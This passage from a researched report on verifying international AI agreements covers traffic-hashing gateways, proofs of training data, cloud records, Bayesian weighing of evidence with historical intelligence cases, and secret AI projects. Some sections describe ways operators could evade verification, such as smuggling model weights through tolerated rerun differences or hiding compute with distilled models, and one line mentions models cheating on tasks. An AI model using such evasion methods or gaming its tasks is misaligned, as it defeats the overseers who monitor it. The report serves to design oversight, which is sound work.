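5. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes. The operator puts the matching data into a secure facility, which recalculates the hashes and reruns the model to see whether it gives the recorded answers. The inspectors learn whether everything matched, but they never see the data.

The operator can't change its records after it learns which batches the inspectors want to check. If 1% of the batches came from undeclared work, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

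A hidden training run might send nothing out of the building for months, so inspectors would not find it directly by checking the traffic. The gateway is mainly meant to stop the operator from taking the finished model out. But inspectors can also add up how much computing the declared work needed and compare it with what the chips could have done. For example, Cankaya and colleagues assume that a site with 100,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation can generate 200 million tokens a second. If the outgoing traffic accounts for only 50 million, the rest of the chips may have been idle, or they may have been training a model or running AI researchers whose work stayed inside. A power meter could help show whether they were idle, since idle chips use much less electricity.

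Storing a year of output from a site that size should be affordable. It would take at most 1,260 petabytes, or about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, which is less than 1% of what such a data center costs.

Nobody has built the complete device yet, and it would be useless if the operator had another way to get data out of the building. The gateway also can't stop every leak by itself, because a rerun of a model may not reproduce its answers exactly. The checks have to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a site with 200,000 chips this way in less than three days. Software that makes models give exactly reproducible answers would reduce this leak, and some developers already have it.

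*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a fuller system of this kind, in which the operator also commits to evidence before inspectors choose what to check. It relies on repeated recalculation and physical monitoring until cryptographic proofs are practical enough to replace them.

### Checking a declaration about training data

The gateway was designed for customer traffic, but its records could also help inspectors check a developer's claims about its training data. A collection of 30 trillion tokens, or about 120 terabytes, has to enter the data center at some point. Traffic volume alone would not reveal it, because a site with 100,000 chips could send that much to its customers in under an hour, by Cankaya and colleagues' deliberately high estimate.

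The hashes are more useful. If a developer declares that it trained on certain files, the secure facility can check whether those files match the traffic that arrived on a particular date. This prevents the developer from secretly substituting a more acceptable dataset after a dispute begins. Inspectors can also choose hashes that the declaration doesn't cover and ask what was in those batches. The records therefore help inspectors check whether the declaration is complete as well as correct, at least for data that came in through the cables.

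The gateway's hashes leave out a lot. Some data may have been in the building before the gateway was installed, and somebody could carry more in on hard drives. The model may also generate its own training data there, as it does in RL. And the hashes show only that the data arrived, not that the developer trained a model on it.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check what data a model was trained on, called proof of training data. The developer gives the verifier a record of the training run: the data in the order the model trained on it, the code, the random seeds and copies of the model saved along the way. The verifier picks a stretch between two saved copies, repeats that part of the training and checks that the result is close to the later copy.

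They also describe a check that takes less computation. For a short time after training on a passage, a model predicts it unusually well. Each saved copy should therefore be especially good at predicting the data that the record lists just before it.

The hashes limit which outside data the developer could have used and when it could have arrived, and the proof connects that data to a particular model. With both in place, a developer that wanted to hide a dataset would have to invent a training record that matched hashes the inspectors already held.

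But the method depends on the operator's cooperation, as Kimpson and colleagues note about proofs of training in general. It can show how a developer trained the model it handed over, but it can't reveal anything about a second model kept secret. A verifier that repeats only a few parts of the training run could also miss a small amount of undeclared data in the rest.

For RL, the record would have to include every attempt the model learned from. Such a record can be small enough to store easily. For example, the 18.7 billion tokens used to update Olmo 3's larger reasoning model take up only about 75 gigabytes.

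### What a cloud provider knows

Many developers rent their chips from a cloud provider, which already has useful records. The provider knows who pays, although the payer could be a front company. It also knows how many chips the customer rented, of what type and for how long, whether a fast network connects them, and how much data went in and out. It normally doesn't examine the customer's code or data, and encryption may prevent it from doing so.

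The provider can use these records to set an upper limit on the size of a training run. Suppose a customer rents 4,000 H100s for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. Each chip has a peak rate of about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so together they could perform at most about 10^25 operations. The provider can therefore rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP at that precision without knowing anything about the customer's software.

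A customer's pattern of use can suggest what kind of work it is doing. A customer that uploads 120 terabytes of text, keeps all its chips busy for weeks and sends little data out is probably pre-training a model. One that receives small requests and sends back small answers all day is probably serving a model. RL could look like either, depending on whether the practice tasks run inside the rented cluster.

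The chip readings that Rahman and Tajdari used are also more trustworthy when the developer rents computing from a provider than when it owns the site. A customer controls its own programs but not the provider's underlying systems, so the readings would be harder for it to falsify, though it could still disguise the work itself.

A customer might also split a training run among several providers so that none of them sees a large run. Rahman and Tajdari point out that proposals for catching this depend on each provider being able to recognize training on its own chips. The providers would then have to share information about their customers with competitors, which they have little reason to do.

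Cloud records are least useful for the largest developers. Google, for example, owns its data centers and is a cloud provider itself, so no independent company holds the records. A government can use its own sites or a domestic provider that will keep its secrets. But if it rents chips abroad because it can't buy enough, the foreign provider will know how many it used and for how long.

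## How strongly a trace supports a conclusion

A cloud provider may know that a government rented thousands of chips for a month without knowing whether it trained anything dangerous on them. A warning about dangerous AI requires several separate conclusions beyond such a record, and each generally needs more evidence than the one before.

### From gathering data to a dangerous capability

| Conclusion | Traces that bear on it | What else could explain them |
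|---|---|---|
| Someone is gathering data | Server logs, bulk book orders, job advertisements for experts | Very little, once the volume is large |
| The data is for AI | Orders for rubrics or RL environments, deliveries to a scanning site | Search engines, price comparison, archives, ordinary software |
| Someone is training a large model | Chip purchases, cooling equipment, the power pulse of training | Serving a finished model, scientific computing |
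| The model is at the frontier | The total amount of computing, insiders' accounts, tests of the model | An inefficient developer with many chips and a mediocre model |
| The model has a dangerous capability | Tests of the model, insiders' accounts, unusual orders such as one for 200 virologists | Medical or defensive research, or an ambition that came to nothing |

The anonymous book orders of 2026 supported conclusions down to roughly the second row of this table. Even after a tracking device led to Amazon's scanning warehouse, outsiders could not tell whether Amazon was training a large model on the books or what such a model could do.

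Most traces of data gathering cannot show whether someone is training a large model or what the model can do. A watcher needs evidence about computing to tell whether the training is happening, and usually needs access to the model, or to somebody who has used it, to learn what it can do.

The conclusions also don't have to come true in this order. A developer can train on an old copy of the web without gathering new data. A fairly small model trained on specialized biological data might be dangerous without being near the frontier.

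A story that includes all five conclusions is less likely than it sounds. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that someone is gathering data and, if so, thinks it 70% likely that the data is for AI. Assuming the earlier conclusions are true at each step, the analyst then thinks it 60% likely that the buyer is training a large model, 50% likely that the model is at the frontier, and 40% likely that it is dangerous. None of these guesses is far-fetched, but multiplying them gives a probability of only about 8% for the whole story.

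### Bayes' rule and a flagged site

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a suspicion. In its simplest form it uses odds, so that a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hidden activity exists than if it does not. A ratio of 1 means the evidence should not change the estimated probability that the activity exists.

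The numbers in this example are invented. A country has 1,000 large industrial sites, and one of them hides an AI project. A monitoring method flags 95% of sites that hide a project (its detection rate) and 1% of sites that don't (its false-alarm rate), so the likelihood ratio of a flag is 95. The odds that any particular site hides the project start at 1 to 999. After a flag, they are 95 to 999, or a probability of about 9%.

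That probability is low, even though the method is accurate, because almost all the sites are innocent. The 999 innocent sites produce about ten false alarms, and the single guilty site produces at most one real alarm. Inspectors who raided a flagged site would be wrong about ten times out of eleven. The method is still useful to them because they can visit about 11 sites instead of 1,000.

A second signal of the same strength multiplies the odds by 95 again, to 9,025 to 999, or about 90%. This works only if the signals are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. Heat and electricity use are not independent, because using electricity produces heat, so an innocent factory that uses enough power to trigger one alarm will probably trigger both. If the second signal largely repeats the first and has a likelihood ratio of only 3,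 the odds rise to 285 to 999, or about 22%.

Whether traces are independent also depends on which innocent explanation the watcher wants to exclude. Chip purchases and orders for expert-written tasks together make it very unlikely that the buyer is a steel mill, but they barely help distinguish a secret AI program from an ordinary AI company, which buys both.

The result also depends heavily on the starting odds. If one site in 100 were guilty, a single flag would mean a 49% chance of guilt. If one in 10,000 were guilty, the chance would be just under 1%. Nobody knows the true proportion for hidden AI projects. Researchers have estimated detection and false-alarm rates for power meters and chip sensors, but there seem to be no comparable figures for web crawls or data purchases. Real calculations will therefore be rough, but they can still show when a conclusion is much too confident.

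### What an empty search shows

The same rule applies when a search finds nothing. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has a hidden project, or odds of 1 to 9. It runs a search that would find such a project 60% of the time and give a false alarm 1% of the time. If the project exists, the search finds nothing 40% of the time, and if it doesn't, 99% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.40/0.99, or about 0.4, and the estimated probability falls to about 4%.

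A second search of the same quality would lower the probability to about 2% if it could find what the first search missed. Photographing the same roofs again would lower it much less. A search also has to suit its target. If a search had only a 5% chance of finding a project on one graphics card in a basement, finding nothing would lower the probability of such a project only from 10% to 9.6%.

### The missing physics papers

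Georgy Flyorov was a Soviet physicist who had helped discover spontaneous fission in 1940. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he tried to keep up with uranium research while serving in the air force, and noticed that foreign journals had stopped publishing articles about it, though such articles had appeared regularly before the war. He concluded from their absence that other countries had made the work secret because they were building an atomic bomb, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

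He was right. American physicists had decided in 1940 to stop publishing on fission, and by 1942 the United States was working on a bomb.

The inference was reasonable because Flyorov knew what normal publication looked like, but it was weaker than it seems in hindsight. TIME reported during the war that American scientific journals in general had adopted voluntary censorship, and that *The Physical Review* was coming out once a month instead of twice. American physicists might also have dropped fission for more urgent war work, as most Soviet physicists had done in 1941. Suppose the silence was almost certain if there was a bomb project and had a one-in-three chance if there wasn't. The likelihood ratio is then about 3, which would raise a 30% suspicion to 56%. That would justify a small research effort but is far from proof.

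Moscow already had much better evidence. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, explains that in October 1941 a spy had delivered a British government report on whether an atomic bomb was feasible. Nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected the report was disinformation. A stolen document has a high likelihood ratio only if an enemy is unlikely to have planted it.

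Stalin ordered a research project in September 1942, after further intelligence arrived about German work. According to a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, it is unclear whether Flyorov's letter alone would have made a difference.

The equivalent in AI would be a research group that regularly published on one subject and then abruptly stopped. An observer can infer almost nothing from the silence of a company that has never published its methods.

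### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, banned the development and production of biological weapons but included no inspections. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its program at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the treaty.

In October 1979 a Russian-language newspaper in West Germany reported a deadly germ accident in the Soviet Union. Wampler and Blanton (2001) report in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* that the CIA at first thought the evidence insufficient, but that analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted communications from that spring. These had been in the files for months, but nobody had known to look for traces of an accident in them. The analysts found signs of roadblocks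 and decontamination trucks around a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk, and of a visit by the defense minister.

In March 1980 the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* considered and rejected other explanations, including a badly run vaccine program. It concluded that there was a "high probability" of an active biological weapons program at the site. The State Department agreed that the accident involved biological warfare stocks, but thought the evidence inadequate to show current production. They therefore disagreed about how much could be concluded from one trace.

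Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence, came to find their explanation plausible. He doubted the American account partly because a Russian-speaking American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. At least 68 people died, but a visitor could easily have missed the deaths in a large city.

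Meselson changed his mind after he took a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) showed that most victims lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military site, parallel to the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Livestock had died farther along the same line. Windborne spores would produce this pattern and bad meat almost certainly would not, so the likelihood ratio was very large. But the pattern didn't show what the site was for. Meselson estimated that no more than a gram of spores had escaped, which was compatible with defensive research, while American experts thought it must have been pounds.

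The American accusations understated the Soviet bioweapons program. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, some of which could together have started producing thousands of tons of agents within a year. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the program's full size became known only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Caution alone does not explain the understatement, because the agencies had also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called yellow rain in Southeast Asia, a claim investigators could not substantiate.

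The program survived partly because its cover stories contained some truth. A University of Maryland (2013) presentation describes three levels of knowledge at Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organization that ran much of the research. The public was told that its institutes did civilian work, and about 15% of their work was civilian. Some staff were told that they were working on defenses. The third level was clearance for the offensive program. At one institute only 30 of 4,200 employees had it, so an outsider who questioned an employee at random had a 0.7% chance of finding someone cleared. Uncleared staff may have known more than that suggests, since the head of Biopreparat's research council thought only a child could have failed to guess the purpose.

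Soviet intelligence also had difficulty interpreting a lack of evidence. Leitenberg reports that between 1971 and 1992 it never found an offensive biological weapons program in the United States, which had ended its program in 1969. Even so, the KGB, the Soviet security service, kept telling Soviet scientists that the Americans had one.

### Iraq before two wars

American analysts made nearly opposite mistakes about Iraq in 1990 and 2002. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, from an official US inquiry into the intelligence on Iraq, covers both. In November 1990, having detected no coordinated nuclear weapons program, analysts concluded that Iraq probably wouldn't have a weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been much closer. They had treated their failure to detect a program as stronger evidence than it was.

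In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, had biological weapons and had resumed making chemical weapons. All three judgments were wrong. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that Iraq had not tried to restart the nuclear program after 1991, and they found no biological stockpile and no substantial chemical one.

The main nuclear evidence was that Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. But the tubes were the same material and exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Many analysts focused on whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge. They should have asked how much more likely Iraq was to order them for centrifuges than for rockets, and it was probably no more likely. The very tight specifications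 did look odd for rockets, but investigators later attributed them partly to engineers who wanted better accuracy and feared being blamed for failures.

When Iraq explained that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a likely cover story. Analysts are sometimes right to distrust a denial, but they can't count both a confession and a denial as evidence of guilt, because if one raises the probability of guilt, the other has to lower it.

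The judgment about chemical weapons depended on a chain of inferences. Satellite images showed a type of tanker truck that Iraq had used for chemical weapons in the 1980s. Analysts inferred that the trucks were carrying chemical weapons, that Iraq's forces therefore already had them, and that production must have restarted. If the trucks were carrying water or fighting fires, all of these inferences failed. The analysts also thought that truck activity had increased from March 2002, when American satellites began taking many more pictures of the sites. Watchers could make the same mistake about web crawlers if they improved their detection software and mistook the extra detections for extra crawling.

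Nearly all the information about mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The commission found that daily reports on a topic seemed to leaders to confirm one another even when they came from the same source. A second report from Curveball had a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it added almost no evidence.

By early 2003 there was also good evidence that Iraq had not revived its nuclear program. The United Nations (2003) summary of a Security Council meeting on March 7 records 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites, with no sign of a revival. The inspectors also reported that Iraqi industry had deteriorated and that many skilled people had left, so Iraq was losing inputs the program would have needed. They had still found no sign of a revived program when they left on March 17, according to UN News' *IAEA should return to Iraq as soon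 as possible, Security Council told*.

Inspectors who can visit sites and take samples have a much better chance of finding a program than analysts had from a distance in 1990. For example, suppose an official was 80% sure that the program existed and thought the inspections had an 80% chance of finding it. If there were no false alarms, the official's confidence should have fallen to 44% when the inspections found nothing. The WMD Commission thought it reasonable to suspect Iraq, given its record, but it criticized analysts for coming to demand proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. It also criticized some of them for treating contrary evidence as a sign of successful hiding.

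### A known company that gets ahead in secret

Low starting odds are much less of a problem when the suspect is a leading AI company. Only a few companies could plausibly automate AI research in secret, so a watcher might reasonably start with a suspicion of 20% instead of one in 1,000. A signal with a likelihood ratio of 95 would raise that to 96%, but a signal that strong is hard to find from outside the company.

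AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* expects companies to keep such progress secret by default. AGI here means an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. The essay gives a guess of three to nine months for the typical delay between a company gaining a new capability and announcing it. It expects leaders to wait longer to announce AGI because they would fear a public backlash, competitors and a government shutdown. In the meantime, a few teams, the company's leadership, its security staff and perhaps some officials would know about it.

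A delay of a few months would also matter more if AI sped up the research. If progress became ten times faster, a six-month delay would hide as much progress as a five-year delay at the old pace.

*Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* argues that data centers look much the same whether they serve customers or run automated researchers. If so, a picture of a busy data center has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and would give little warning of automated research. Pictures of ten data centers would be no better, because multiplying likelihood ratios of 1 still gives 1.

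The company could also hide any mismatch between its computing power and its public products. It could serve small models distilled from its secret ones, which would keep its products competitive and leave most of its chips free for research. It could justify delaying a release by announcing that the model still cheated on its tasks. And it could move staff whom AI had replaced to other teams, to avoid a conspicuous wave of departures.

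The most obvious objection is that employees would leak the secret. If each insider independently has a 1% chance of revealing it, a leak is almost certain with 1,000 insiders, but the chance is only 26% with 30. The argument therefore depends heavily on replacing people with AI workers. The company could also monitor its AI workers completely and erase their memories. The Soviet biological program kept most of its secrets for well over a decade with thousands of employees, but it had the KGB. An AI company has much less power over its staff, though it might need to keep the secret only for months.

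A leak would also have to convince people. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* predicts that the public would dismiss a post claiming that AI was massively speeding up research, because people have exaggerated AI so often. Such claims are common even when nothing special is happening, so their likelihood ratio is low. One commenter on the essay thought that a whistleblower would need the model's research results, logs of its work or a large set of internal messages. These would be much stronger evidence because they are harder to fake. Another commenter suggested that a company could arrange false leaks in advance so that nobody would believe the real one.

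Funding is another obstacle for a secret project, because investors like to see growing sales. According to the essay, private investors have paid for projects costing tens of billions of dollars, such as the Channel Tunnel, at about $21 billion in today's money, and a $54 billion gas project in Australia. These examples show that the money exists, but those investors knew what they were paying for. Investors in a secret project would have to trust the company or become insiders, and more insiders would increase the risk of a leak. The company might avoid some of these problems by selling limited access to its best models to a few very profitable customers, such as trading firms.

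The need for customers could be the strongest objection. The AI Futures Project concedes that secrecy would be difficult if AGI had to learn from millions of customer interactions, but it doesn't expect this to be necessary. If Reed is right, a company could not secretly build an AI better than people at everything, but it could still secretly automate AI research. A company with customers could also have a secret lead, since it could learn from people using its weaker models.

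Foreign spies might discover a secret project even if the public didn't. The AI Futures Project expects the Chinese government to learn of a secret American AGI project, and compares this with the wartime atomic bomb project, which American officials managed to hide from Congress but not from Stalin. According to Holloway, the British report on the bomb reached Moscow in October 1941, the same month that Roosevelt's science adviser briefed him on it.

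## How a monitoring regime would use the signals

A government that learns about a rival's project from a spy can decide by itself what to do. An international monitoring regime needs agreed steps, because the accused country will dispute the evidence and other members will want to examine it. Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties suggest a sequence like this:

1. A developer or government declares its chips, its large training runs and perhaps its training data.
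2. Analysts compare the declaration with other records, such as chip sales, electricity use, crawler statistics and insiders' reports.
3. When something doesn't fit, they look for ordinary explanations and check whether the odd records came from independent sources.
4. They ask the party concerned to explain.
5. If they can't check the explanation from a distance, inspectors visit.
6. The members decide on a response, which may be anything from closing the file to sanctions.

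A crawl or an order for practice tasks rarely breaks a rule by itself. Data traces would mostly help analysts notice gaps in a declaration.

### Declarations that the law already requires

Since August 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that release a new general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training data. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. They use a European Commission template to report the main datasets, the names of their crawlers, the dates when the crawlers ran, and the websites that supplied the most content. They also provide information about users' data and synthetic data. Companies give sizes only in broad bands, and the top band for text starts at 10 trillion tokens, so readers can't tell a collection of 15 trillion tokens from one of 60 trillion.

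A regulator could use website logs to check parts of such a summary. Suppose a large news site's logs show millions of visits from a company's crawler, but the site isn't on the company's list of main websites. The regulator would have good reason to ask whether the company discarded the pages before training or left the site out to avoid a copyright claim.

The Act also requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10^25 FLOP, or after the company learns that it will. Companies plan such runs well ahead, so this is probably the closest thing in current law to advance notice of a training run. About 10,000 H100s could do 10^25 FLOP in a month. If a data center of that size showed signs of training for two months and the Commission had heard nothing, it would want to know why. The Commission has been able to impose fines for breaches since August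 2, 2026.

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers who offer generative AI to Californians must post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources, the approximate size, the collection dates and whether they bought or licensed any of the data. The law does not require developers to give notice of training runs. xAI sued to block the law at the end of 2025, arguing that it forced the company to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case was pending.

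These laws apply mainly to models that companies offer to the public. The AI Act excludes models built only for military or national security purposes, and a company that keeps its best model for internal research may not have to disclose anything. Disclosures can help check what known companies say about their products, but a secret project would not file any.

### The thresholds in the draft agreement

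*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would go much further, banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. The first limit is about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 and a tenth of the EU's notification threshold.

Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval. The developer would have to submit its code and give officials supervised access to all its training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree before training started. Every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents would move to a declared facility, and governments would have 120 days to register these clusters.

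Koopmanschap and Barten list thresholds from three other 2025 proposals: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The last two set hardware limits in operations per second, which the table converts to H100-equivalents.

| Proposal | Bans training above | Monitors or licenses training above | Monitors or licenses clusters above |
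|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | No threshold | No threshold |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 100 H100-equivalents |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 1,000 H100-equivalents |

The bans' compute limits differ by a factor of a thousand. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute chose low limits for its draft because nobody can predict how much training will produce a dangerous model. It also expects algorithms to keep improving. If training became three times as efficient each year, then four years from now a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes about 8 × 10^25 FLOP today. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training.

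The draft's timetable for disputes is fast by diplomatic standards, but if the first warning came when training began, the forbidden model could exist before inspectors entered the site. A country that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the governing council then orders an inspection, the country has 24 hours to open the site. The process would take at least six days, plus the council's time to decide, while 10,000 H100s running at a realistic speed would pass 10^24 FLOP in about three days.

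The best argument for adding data traces to a monitoring regime is probably that a developer generally orders practice tasks or copies web pages before it trains on them, sometimes months before.

### A hospital data center with too many busy chips

In a hypothetical case of how the steps might work, a member of the agreement declares a data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents and says the center only runs existing models for the country's hospitals. The regime follows the draft's rules, but also requires data suppliers to report large orders and a gateway to record fingerprints of the traffic that leaves the building.

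In March, a supplier reports that a contractor for the health ministry has bought 30,000 expert-written tasks about hospital administration, each with a scoring rubric. Meanwhile, the data center's outgoing traffic is only 40% of what its chips could produce, but its power meter readings suggest that nearly all of them are busy.

Reinforcement learning would explain both records, since it uses tasks with rubrics and keeps chips busy without sending much data out of the building. One record comes from a private company and the other from an electricity meter, so a single error is unlikely to have produced both. Each record could also have an innocent explanation. Hospitals may want rubrics to test a model before they rely on it, and the chips may be doing work whose results stay in the building. If the 6,000 unexplained chips had been training for 60 days, they could have done about 1.2 ×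 10^25 FLOP, twelve times the draft's limit.

When the analysts ask for an explanation, the ministry says that it bought the tasks for testing and is using the spare chips to summarize old patient records. The analysts can estimate how much computing the testing would need. If the ministry ran each task ten times and each attempt took 10,000 tokens, the whole test would take 3 billion tokens. By Cankaya and colleagues' deliberately high estimate of chip speed, the data center could generate that in two and a half minutes. Even at a hundredth of that speed, it would take about four hours. Testing may be why the ministry ordered the tasks, but it would take too little time to account for the spare chips.

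The patient records might explain them, but the ministry can't lawfully send the records abroad, so inspectors visit. They pick jobs at random from the data center's logs, and a secure computer reruns them and reports only whether the results match. The jobs turn out to be genuine and account for 5,700 of the 6,000 chips. The other 300 were training an openly available model on the purchased tasks so that it could handle hospital paperwork. That run took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, most of it for generating attempts and only 8 × 10^22 for updating the model.

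Whether the ministry broke the ban depends on which computing counts toward the training run. If all of it counts, the run was six times over the draft's post-training limit. If only the updates count, the run was just under the limit, and the ministry's offense was failing to declare it. The draft's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning but doesn't settle this point. The answer matters because, under the draft, unauthorized development above the limits is presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence.

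The council could require extra monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. The draft also allows members to sabotage or bomb AI facilities as a last resort. In this case, it would make sense to stop the run, test the model and watch the ministry more closely. Analysts who had only the meter would have detected undeclared work without learning its purpose, and those who had only the order would probably have accepted that it was for testing.

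### When a country refuses

North Korea's case shows what can happen when a country won't let inspectors in. In 1992 it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, once, in 1990. Samples taken by IAEA inspectors indicated that it had done so several times, and American satellite images showed two sites that looked like hidden stores of nuclear waste. In early 1993 the agency demanded access to the sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

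The agency had found the discrepancy within about a year of the declaration, so detection worked quite well. But the agency could not force North Korea to open the sites, and its member states did not agree on a response that would force it to.

The draft agreement has a similar weakness in its challenge inspections, which need the consensus of the Executive Council. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a country no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but Scher notes that no member has ever requested one.

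Baker and colleagues suggest that members could treat refusal itself as a violation. Otherwise a guilty country would always do better to refuse. But a country might also refuse because the building contains unrelated military secrets, and the other members would then have to punish it without knowing what it had done.

### Why the proposals leave out data gathering

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the policies in eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. To find hidden computing capacity, six use satellites, five use aircraft, five monitor power and five rely on whistleblowers. Four use informants or interviews, two monitor what AI researchers are working on or where they are employed, and two use signals intelligence. The comparison has no category for data gathering.

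The absence is partly due to how Koopmanschap and Barten framed the question. They studied agreements that control hardware and defined hidden capacity as hidden chips, so a web crawler didn't fit naturally into their comparison. Their table also misses some methods. It doesn't list signals intelligence for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, although the draft's definition of national technical means includes it.

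The proposals mostly leave out data collection. The draft describes eleven methods for locating chips, from sales records to sting operations, and none involves data collection. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods. It would have banks watch for large transactions related to AI development, but all its examples concern hardware. Baker and colleagues' six layers are all for checking on large-scale computing. The main goals in Scher and Thiergart's report are to locate chips, check for large training runs and verify tests of models. Scher helped write two of the eight proposals, so they don't represent eight independent decisions to leave data out.

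Under these proposals, inspectors would examine training data only after a developer has declared it. Scher, for example, considers limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data, which would make the model less useful for automated AI research. Inspectors would sort the declared data into code and other material, without needing to find out where the developer got it.

Starting with chips makes sense because they are much easier to see and count than data. Collecting data is also usually legal and would remain legal under the draft, so finding a crawler would not reveal a violation.

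For these reasons, a monitoring regime shouldn't rely on data traces, but it should still consider them. Wasil and colleagues' financial monitoring could include payments to companies that sell practice tasks. The draft's whistleblower protections already cover suppliers and contractors, and they cancel any confidentiality agreement that would stop someone from reporting a violation, so an expert who wrote tasks for a secret project could report it. The regime would only need to tell such people what to look for.

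### Insiders and the 28 mechanisms

Scher's paper, presented at a workshop in 2026, catalogs 28 mechanisms for verifying limits on AI research. Eight are for finding covert projects, twelve for monitoring known organizations, and five for checking what declared chips are doing. The other three are meant to keep dangerous models, methods and data from spreading. Scher ranked the mechanisms informally by cost and benefit. Some need years of development, while others, such as interviews, could start quickly.

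For known organizations, Scher puts AI-assisted code review first. A program would read a company's code and research documents and report to inspectors only whether it had found forbidden work. Another promising mechanism is for inspectors to review the code for every large run on declared chips. A covert team could develop a new training method on a few hidden chips, but it would want a large cluster to get the full benefit. If it runs the method on declared chips, inspectors may notice that nobody has published it.

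Scher puts whistleblowers first among the ways to detect covert projects. They can report what satellites can't detect, such as the purpose of a dataset. Whistleblowing also needs no new technology and intrudes less on innocent people than most alternatives. Scher and the drafters both propose asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

Money may help too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. Wasil and colleagues describe three people who shared $83 million for revealing that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds. This model works well for companies, which can pay large fines. A state project pays no fine, so another government would have to provide the reward. The drafters worry that this would look like paying people to betray their country.

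Rewards also attract people who make up stories. The man who invented Iraq's mobile weapons laboratories, for example, was seeking asylum. A regime should probably pay only for evidence it can check, such as purchase orders, a building's location or copies of training records.

Employees may be afraid to talk to inspectors even with good legal protection. Wasil and colleagues point out that a government could also physically prevent its staff from contacting inspectors, so they suggest regular face-to-face interviews with employees. Another advantage of these interviews is that everybody gets one, so agreeing to talk doesn't mark anyone as a traitor.

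Existing whistleblower protections are narrower than these proposals would need. The drafters note that EU whistleblower law covers people who report breaches of the AI Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage them, so a purchasing clerk who reported a strange data order might not qualify.

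All of this depends on people knowing what a project is doing. Scher expects AI systems to do much, perhaps all, of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. A covert project might then need computers but hardly any researchers, which would make whistleblowers much less useful. It would still need someone to maintain the computers, but that person may not know what is running on them.

### Combining sources as nuclear inspectors do

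According to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), the IAEA evaluates each country's nuclear program about once a year. Its analysts compare three kinds of information: the country's declarations, inspectors' measurements and observations, and information from open sources, the agency's databases and other governments. They look for contradictions among these rather than waiting for one decisive signal.

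For open sources, the agency has a database that automatically collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility and estimates its relevance. Analysts then spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the tags and discarding mistakes.

Krawec recommends a public database of this kind for AI and thinks independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission. Its proposed contents include research papers, patents and hardware shipping information. Researchers could easily add job advertisements from data suppliers, announcements of licensing deals, published crawler statistics and the training-data summaries that companies file in Europe and California. But the database would need its own crawler, and many websites now block crawlers.

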